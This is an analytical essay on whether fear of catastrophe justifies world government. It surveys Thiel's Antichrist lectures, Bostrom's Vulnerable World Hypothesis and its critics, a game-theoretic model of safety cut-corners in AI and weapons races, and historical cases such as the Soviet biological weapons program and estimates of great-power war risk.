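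Peter Thiel explained how a world government might come about in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. Two novels from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, describe an Antichrist who rules the world, but neither gives a convincing account of how he wins power. Thiel argued that since 1945 a would-be ruler could win it by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it. He also objected to the slogan "one world or none", which makes world government look like the only alternative to death. "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same choice, but both options sound bad, so people look for a third.

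Thiel developed the idea in four lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Arc Magazine quotes him as saying that stagnation and existential risk are "complementary, not contradictory", because fear of existential risk pushes people toward stagnation and distracts them from it.

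*Armageddon oder Antichrist?* reports that Peter Thiel spoke behind closed doors at the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences in Paris on 26 January 2026. *Peter Thiel comes to Paris to speak about the Antichrist* says his audience was a working group on the future of democracy. Lichtenberg (2026), citing Le Monde and Politico, reported that Thiel now linked his warnings to the "end of modernity" and used the climate activist Greta Thunberg as a central example of the forces pushing the West toward a terminal crisis.

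Thiel's argument does not depend on the theology. Like Caplan's, it begins with people accepting a world authority because they fear extinction. To stop AI everywhere, Thiel said, this authority might have to monitor every keystroke. Nobody could move away from it, so he expects very high taxes, as in an East Germany with no escape. Leaving most decisions to local governments would not help much, because the world authority would still have to control anything related to weapons or the climate. If it also held back technology until growth stopped, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and politics would become nastier and more autocratic. Thiel added that the authority might fail to prevent the disaster anyway.

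Thiel accepts that fears about AI are worth taking seriously, but thinks a society with no growth is even more dangerous. He also thinks people should worry more about world government than about Armageddon, because "no one's worried about it". That is an exaggeration, since Bostrom included a repressive world government in his list of existential risks in 2002. If the danger were neglected, that would be a reason to study it, but would not make it more likely.

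History also counts against Thiel's account. The fear that followed Hiroshima led states to build more bombs rather than form a world government, so fear can drive an arms race as easily as a union.

Thiel often treats much smaller steps as moves toward a world state. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the Antichrist of Thiel's theory as a technology and climate regulator. In *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, Tuddenham (2026) reported that Thiel called AI regulation a step toward "one world government". But a country can regulate AI without giving up any sovereignty, and Thiel, as a technology investor, has an obvious interest in less regulation. His argument is stronger for tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, which he discussed in the 2025 lectures. Through these, independent states can cooperate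 to take away part of the exit option, although the same measures also make it harder for criminals to hide money.

Thiel takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, and Arc Magazine argues that he misreads the passage. The secular argument does not depend on his reading.

A more common complaint, made in Christensen's *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, is that Thiel warns against authoritarian systems while making money from surveillance tools that could enable them. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that the Antichrist could use Palantir's technology, and Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, made a similar point in December 2026. None of this proves Thiel wrong about world government. But his argument depends on surveillance that can reach everyone, because a ruler who wanted to stop all science would need enough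 technology to watch every laboratory. Companies that build surveillance tools for national governments bring that closer.

Thiel also makes an exception to his warning about fear. Reason magazine reports that he spoke approvingly of an anti-communism that allowed "some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were so much worse. He attributes the same reasoning, about a different enemy, to the Antichrist.

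He has said little about how to avoid both catastrophes. In the Hoover interview he wanted to keep trade and some globalization, but to have treaties negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade and will hold out for better terms. Tougher trade negotiators would not stop a state from building a weapon that its neighbors could not survive. In the 2025 lectures he declined to offer a systematic formula. Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complained that another four lectures, in Nashville in autumn 2026, lasted about six hours without delivering what they had promised.

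## The case that an ungoverned world destroys itself

Caplan and Thiel warned against uniting the world out of fear of extinction. Their warning is much weaker if the fear is justified and only a united world could remove the danger. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how both could be true.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than careful policy. It can't put a ball back once drawn, because technologies can't be un-invented.

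The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagined a history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that history, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed physics departments, the people it shut out would have tried to guess the reason.

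In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, once cities began to explode, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build more of them.

### The exact hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom used this term for a world with three features:

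1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom called these few the "apocalyptic residual".

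He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

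This threshold falls far short of extinction. Bostrom chose it because even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He also defined a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the result is an existential catastrophe.

The difference between the two versions matters a lot when the alternative is permanent tyranny. Losing 15% of humanity would be an immense disaster, but the survivors could probably rebuild, whereas a locked-in world government might never end. A longtermist who would accept the risk of such a government therefore needs the stronger version, or at least evidence that devastation would often lead to a permanent catastrophe.

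### Four kinds of black ball

Bostrom sorted the possible vulnerabilities into four types. In Type 1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. His main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to count as Type 1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

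Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

In Type 2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could hide nuclear missiles in submarines and retaliate after any attack. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first would have survived relatively unharmed, so mutual fear could easily have led to war.

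Reality may have come fairly close to this. Bostrom quoted a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a time when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Experts disagree about how lucky the world was to avoid nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to one at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability has always been very low.

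Type 2b involves a great many people who each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the combined emissions of drivers and factories raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. Bostrom guessed that saving less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into a harmful act of this kind.

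Type 0 is an accident that happens even though everyone takes ordinary care. In 1954, American scientists tested a bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its lithium isotopes would not contribute. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If it could have, and they had made a similar mistake, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

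But igniting the atmosphere would not have been a clear case of Type 0. Suppose the scientists had found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom counted that as Type 2a, because it results from rivalry. He reserved Type 0 for disasters that even a well-coordinated humanity would have caused by accident. His clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter, which physicists consider extremely unlikely.

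### Why Bostrom rejected a halt to invention

Bostrom rejected the most obvious response, which is to stop inventing things. He counted scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as technologies, so a complete halt would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thought this was unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, namely permanent stagnation. The world authority that Thiel fears, which stops all science, would therefore be a failure by Bostrom's standards too. Bostrom wanted policing and global governance to make it safe to keep inventing.

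He did favor having researchers and governments slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. This approach gains time but would not be enough if destruction still had the advantage over protection at technological maturity.

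Changing people's motives could help with Type 2a, where a few governments make the decisions. It would do much less for Type 1. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be, so he treated a weapon that lets one person kill a million people as roughly as likely as one that lets them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The range from one million to 8 billion covers a factor of 8,000. Halving the number of attackers makes the difference only in a band that covers a factor of 2:

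log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 8%

In most of the remaining cases, half the attackers would still be more than enough.

### Which dangers need policing and which need global governance

That left Bostrom with two general remedies, extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Each vulnerability calls for a different mix.

| Type | Example | Who causes the damage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
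| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few people who want destruction | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to do the policing |
| 2a | Safe first strike | States with an incentive to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of ordinary people | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | Disastrous physics experiment | Well-meaning people who are unlucky | More caution, which neither remedy guarantees |

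For Type 1, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI systems, which alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He calculated that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

Domestic surveillance does little to reduce the Type 2a risk, where the danger comes from governments themselves. It might increase that risk, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A global authority could order all states to give up their nuclear weapons, and it could send inspectors to check that they had. It might also keep an arsenal in case a state cheated.

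Some dangers need both remedies. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that failed to prevent it would endanger everyone, even if it failed because its constitution protected privacy. This case is the hardest for Caplan and Somin to answer, because the attack could come from one of the free neighboring countries they value as a refuge and an example.

The authority would need to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave most other matters to states. It would not have to be democratic. Bostrom acknowledged that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice. Anyone worried about tyranny would consider this one of the worst ways to get a world authority.

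Bostrom doubted that governments could wait to act until a danger was obvious. Decades of fear about nuclear war led to only limited disarmament. If a blogger published a recipe for mass destruction, the authorities might have only hours or days to react, so they would need to have the surveillance system already built and on standby.

He admitted that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggested designing the system so that it could operate only with the permission of several independent bodies. He also argued that a well-intentioned system built in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one from being built during a crisis. But a later government could still take over the well-intentioned system, and would then have most of what it needed for totalitarian control.

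### What Bostrom conceded

Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason to favor surveillance and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

He did not judge whether either would be desirable overall, and wrote that the paper covered "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because people already know them well. He did warn that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the rulers might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. This is close to Caplan's argument about free neighbors.

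Bostrom suggested starting with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology labs and tighter rules for the labs' suppliers. But the paper's opening summary says that to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Given that wording, it is understandable that some readers thought he was recommending such a system.

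### What a safe record can show

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, pointed out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He proposed a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with governance as weak as it is now. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

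To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never see a fire. But once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that spread across the sands and consumed everything. Nielsen had not checked the chemistry in detail. The example makes it easier to believe that science could uncover an unsuspected danger, but it is not evidence that Earth has one.

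Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, tried to work out how dangerous inventions could be, given that humanity has survived so far. Tabarrok estimated that people have made somewhere between 220 million and a billion inventions, in Bostrom's broad sense. Taking the higher figure, suppose that every 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all of them would have been:

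0.99993¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Survival so far is therefore unsurprising even at that level of risk. But if the rate of invention keeps growing, Tabarrok calculated, people might make 3 billion inventions a year in two centuries' time. At the same risk per invention, the chance of getting through just one such year would be:

0.99993³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 12%

The true risk per invention could be far lower or even zero, but a long safe record is only weak reassurance if invention is about to become much faster.

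### Hanson on extreme cases

Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in November 2018. He did not mind Bostrom looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance, but he objected to the claim that its downsides are already well known. He wanted an equal search for its unfamiliar dangers, like those he had been writing about.

Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Legal experts warn against changing the law to fit an extreme case, and he thought the same might apply to policies based on extreme but very unlikely futures. Some of these scenarios favor more governance and others favor less, and it may be very hard to weigh them. He added that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to fears about nanotechnology. He also raised an empirical objection, doubting that small groups are becoming more destructive.

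The legal maxim makes sense partly because courts see many ordinary cases and can correct their mistakes later. There may be no chance to correct a mistake that kills a billion people or creates a world government that can't be removed. The maxim also counts against Hanson's own scenarios, such as a world government that commits collective suicide. His better point is that people should search equally hard on both sides, and the result could favor either. Hanson concluded that improving governance should be a priority, so that people get more of its benefits with fewer of its dangers.

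### Faster progress as protection

Tabarrok argued that even if the urn contains black balls, more technology may be the best protection. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems could each defeat an engineered pathogen. If every black ball has at least one antidote, people should draw many balls at once, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive before the black ball or with it.

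The benefit may be small. Imagine an urn of a hundred balls with one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes first. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes in an earlier handful than the antidote is:

½ × (1 − 9/99) ≈ 45%

They would have to draw fifty at a time to get it down to about 25%.

Tabarrok's second argument is that faster technological progress shortens the period of danger. Suppose a black ball would arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 30, leaving 20 years of exposure. If technology advanced twice as fast, they would arrive in 5 and 15 years, leaving only 10. This is a better argument, because faster progress brings late protective inventions forward by the most years.

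Some readers objected that an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a pathogen only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people all over the world. If deploying the antidote took five years, the world would be exposed for five years even if the pathogen and the antidote were discovered on the same day. In the previous example, the period of danger would be 15 years instead of 10. Faster progress would still help, but it could not make up for a slow rollout.

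Tabarrok answered that a true antidote must be powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball if both appear together. Defining antidotes this way saves the argument, but makes it much less obvious that every black ball has one. Bostrom agreed that a vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. They disagree about whether protection would arrive in time, which depends on the offense-defense balance.

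Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggested that researchers map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the technology trees in strategy games, and use the map to steer away from the dangerous ones. Tabarrok is more doubtful that anyone can predict the distant effects of research. A public map could also help attackers. According to Nielsen, a physicist worked out a design for a crude nuclear bomb after the weapons designer Ted Taylor remarked in a book on how simple it would be to make one.

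### Whether a global state would be safer

Tabarrok also argued that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. States have caused the human disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's.

This record does not clearly favor a divided world, since the Mongols were conquering other states. It also comes from times when only large organizations could kill millions of people, so it is little evidence of what individuals could do with a Type 1 technology.

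A global state would have to stay in power to carry out its mission. Tabarrok thought that at least 15% of the population might strongly resist such strict control, and that executing them all would itself meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The state would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions that could create rival centers of power, as new industries once did in feudal Europe. It would want dangerous weapons for itself and might stop anyone else from developing antidotes.

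The claim about mass execution is the weakest part of this argument, since the Soviet Union kept control of its people for decades after Stalin without returning to mass murder. It is more plausible that rulers would hold back technology to protect themselves, because they could present every ban as a safety measure.

Tabarrok also pointed out that a government with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. Most governments could end wasteful farm and fossil fuel subsidies, but keep paying them because well-organized groups benefit. A world state would face the same pressures on a larger scale. Its leaders would have a stronger personal motive to stop a pandemic, though perhaps only if it could kill them.

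Critics rightly complained that Tabarrok overstated what Bostrom recommends. Tabarrok's essay calls global surveillance Bostrom's "one-size-fits all antidote", although Bostrom offered several remedies and did not judge whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its harms. The essay also quotes Bostrom as saying that no state could be allowed to forgo continuous surveillance of its citizens. In the original passage, Bostrom was discussing a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious use, and he allowed for other safeguards if they worked equally well. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but he pointed to the opening summary of Bostrom's paper and maintained that a global surveillance state would do more harm than good even if a black ball were coming.

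One reader suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only during a limited period of high risk. Tabarrok replied that nobody has shown how to make a government give up such powers afterward, and Bostrom did not show this either.

Tabarrok and Bostrom largely agreed on smaller measures. Tabarrok accepted that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing of risky technologies might have a similar effect. Bostrom also favored such measures, but warned that they might be temporary and would cover only some of the dangers.

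Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. Ćirković proposed that totalitarianism drives people into the apocalyptic residual, and named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The evidence is thin, since Ćirković relied mainly on the novel and on general studies of totalitarianism. On Bostrom's assumptions, even doubling the residual would change the outcome in only about 8% of cases, as would halving it.

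It may matter more where people who want to cause a catastrophe end up working. The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that if surveillance blocked every other route, they would try to get jobs running it.

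## How rivalry between states erodes safety

Governments racing to build a new weapon can endanger everyone without malice. Each would prefer to test thoroughly, but has a reason to test a little less because a rival might finish first. Such races are one source of Bostrom's Type 2a vulnerabilities.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), later published in the journal *AI and Society* (2016). They designed the model for artificial intelligence but noted that it also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

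Several teams compete to build the technology. Each has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never use their technology.

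A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams do not care who wins when *e* = 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one team cuts its safety to 80%, its chance of winning rises to 68%, and its chance of winning safely becomes:

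0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 54%

Cutting safety benefits the team that does it, so its rival has a reason to cut too. Both keep cutting until they reach 50% safety. Each team still wins half the time, as it did at the start, but half of all wins now end in disaster, so each team's chance of winning safely has fallen from 50% to 25%.

With *n* teams, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the cut also adds a danger of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

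*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

Teams take full precautions if µ/(*en*) is more than 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity (*e*) or the number of teams (*n*) grows. It rises with µ, which measures how much teams differ in skill, because a shortcut rarely changes the result when those differences are large.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

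| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

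Wherever there is any risk, halving enmity reduces it. Going from two teams to five usually increases the risk, but not when skill matters a lot, enmity is moderate and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for a real weapons program, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out every cause of disaster except rivalry, so in it a single team with no rivals would take full precautions and face no risk. Real governments make honest mistakes, as American scientists did with the Castle Bravo bomb, and a world government would make them too. The model better supports the more modest conclusion that fewer and friendlier rivals are usually safer. Reducing five competitors to two would help a lot and would not require a world government.

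### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that cannot judge its own skill doesn't know whether a shortcut on safety would win it the race or spoil a race it would have won anyway. A team that learns it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it takes that risk.

When everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in skill and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. If the second team holds back, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

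*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With enmity at 1 and a lead of only 0.1, the leader can maintain only 10% safety, leaving a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that "we'd be better off not knowing".

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this conclusion depends on an unrealistic assumption. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. They studied two states and let the one with the lower score win some of the time. How often it wins depends on what they call decisiveness, *m*:

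chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if decisiveness (*m*) is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. When decisiveness is low, a state gains very little by taking a shortcut on safety, so both states stay careful. Risk generally rises with decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because two evenly matched states can see that a small shortcut would no longer settle the race, so both become more careful. Under secrecy, a weak state keeps taking risks because it assumes it is behind.

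The two models agree on more than this suggests. Armstrong and colleagues also found that openness can be safer when enmity and µ are both low, as in the third row of the table. In both models, states that know nothing about anyone's skill are at least as safe as states that know only their own. But in the earlier model, openness never helps when enmity is at its maximum, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it can help even very hostile states if luck plays a large enough part.

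They also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. This makes both states less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If autocracies worry less about disasters, they expect a democracy to take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like the weak teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, without knowing exactly when the race would end. Falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't show that people would gamble with everyone's lives.

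### The bomb and the missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues see the race for the first atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent far more on the project and kept its results secret. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

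Fear of Germany does not fully explain the risks the Manhattan Project took, though. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first nuclear test. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose. A dangerous program that begins because of a race may continue after the rival drops out.

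The missile race of the 1950s shows that a false belief about a rival's strength can do as much damage as a true one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had built more than a thousand.

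The missile race fits the model only loosely, because the model's danger is that a new technology goes wrong when the winner first uses it, and the missile race was mostly about building more of a weapon that both sides already had. But the buildup also risked accidents. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* reports that the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and that false alarms were common. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The spy plane's pilot turned back before the fighters met.

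### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons program, and it soon destroyed its stockpiles. It then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and opened for signature in April 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union had removed on-site inspections from the British draft of the treaty. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) testified to Congress that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971, just before signing.

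The Soviet biological weapons program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some of them could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest program of its kind. It also endangered Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who misdate the accident to 1982, put the death toll at over a hundred.

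The evidence is mixed on whether American deception led the Soviet Union to race against a program that did not exist. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its germ warfare program. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes a history in which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that this "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. But in his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Soviet documents he had obtained, dated 1986 to 1992, do not mention it.

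Rivalry is at best part of the explanation for the Soviet biological weapons program. Leitenberg points out that the program began in 1928, when no other country had one. He assigns much of the responsibility for keeping it going to a small group of senior scientists, generals and defense officials, who lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and kept their jobs after Boris Yeltsin promised to dismiss them. A world government might have just as much trouble controlling its own weapons laboratories.

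Still, the case is strong evidence that one country's restraint does not guarantee another's, and that a treaty without inspections may not either. It also shows a benefit of having rival states. The director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in 1989, which would have been impossible under a single world government. What he revealed let the British and American governments confront Moscow. They raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 without success, but got a public admission from Yeltsin in 1992. Despite this pressure, three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

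### How great-power war adds to existential risk

Rivalry can also lead to war between great powers, the states with the most military and economic strength. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that such war adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the danger from nuclear weapons had risen since he wrote his book on existential risk, and that a new arms race was likely. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals could not be extended beyond February 2026.

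*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) describes three routes to catastrophe. International tension can make states less willing to cooperate and quicker to build dangerous weapons, even if they never fight. A war can destroy civilization directly, or it can leave the world vulnerable to a later disaster or to a victor who imposes a permanent tyranny.

Clare put the total risk at 1% to 2% before 2100, with more than 99% of it coming from weapons nobody has invented yet. He thought it more likely than not that states would develop powerful new weapons. He gave a 30% to 70% chance that states would use them if there was a great-power war, and 5% to 30% if there was not. If states used them during a war, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.5% to 25%. Because the model includes some peacetime disasters, preventing war would not remove all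 of the risk. Clare thought the chance that a war would end in permanent global totalitarianism was only about 1 in 10,000.

In a second post, Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, estimated the chance of war. Great powers have fought about two wars a century, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of the 77 years of peace that followed the Second World War would have been:

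0.98⁷⁷ ≈ 21%

That is low, but not low enough to show that anything has changed. Clare compared this "constant risk" hypothesis with a "durable peace" hypothesis, on which nuclear weapons, trade and other changes have cut the yearly risk by 80%, to 0.4%. On that hypothesis, 77 years of peace had a 73% chance. Clare started out 65% confident in constant risk and 35% confident in durable peace. Updating on the peace reverses these numbers:

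(0.35 × 0.73) / (0.35 × 0.73 + 0.65 × 0.21) ≈ 65%

Weighting the two hypotheses this way gives about a 45% chance of a great-power war before 2100. In a later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance by 2050 at about one in three.

*How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) gives a rough estimate of just under 1% for the chance that a war causes human extinction by 2100. Clare started from work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a power law to the number of soldiers killed in past wars. In a power law, a war ten times as deadly is always rarer by the same factor, however large the wars get. Extending the curve to 8 billion deaths gave at least a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war would cause extinction. Clare doubled this, partly because the data leave out civilians, and assumed a war of some kind every two years under constant risk. The final estimate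 combines this scenario with the durable peace hypothesis, which assumes fewer wars and less escalation.

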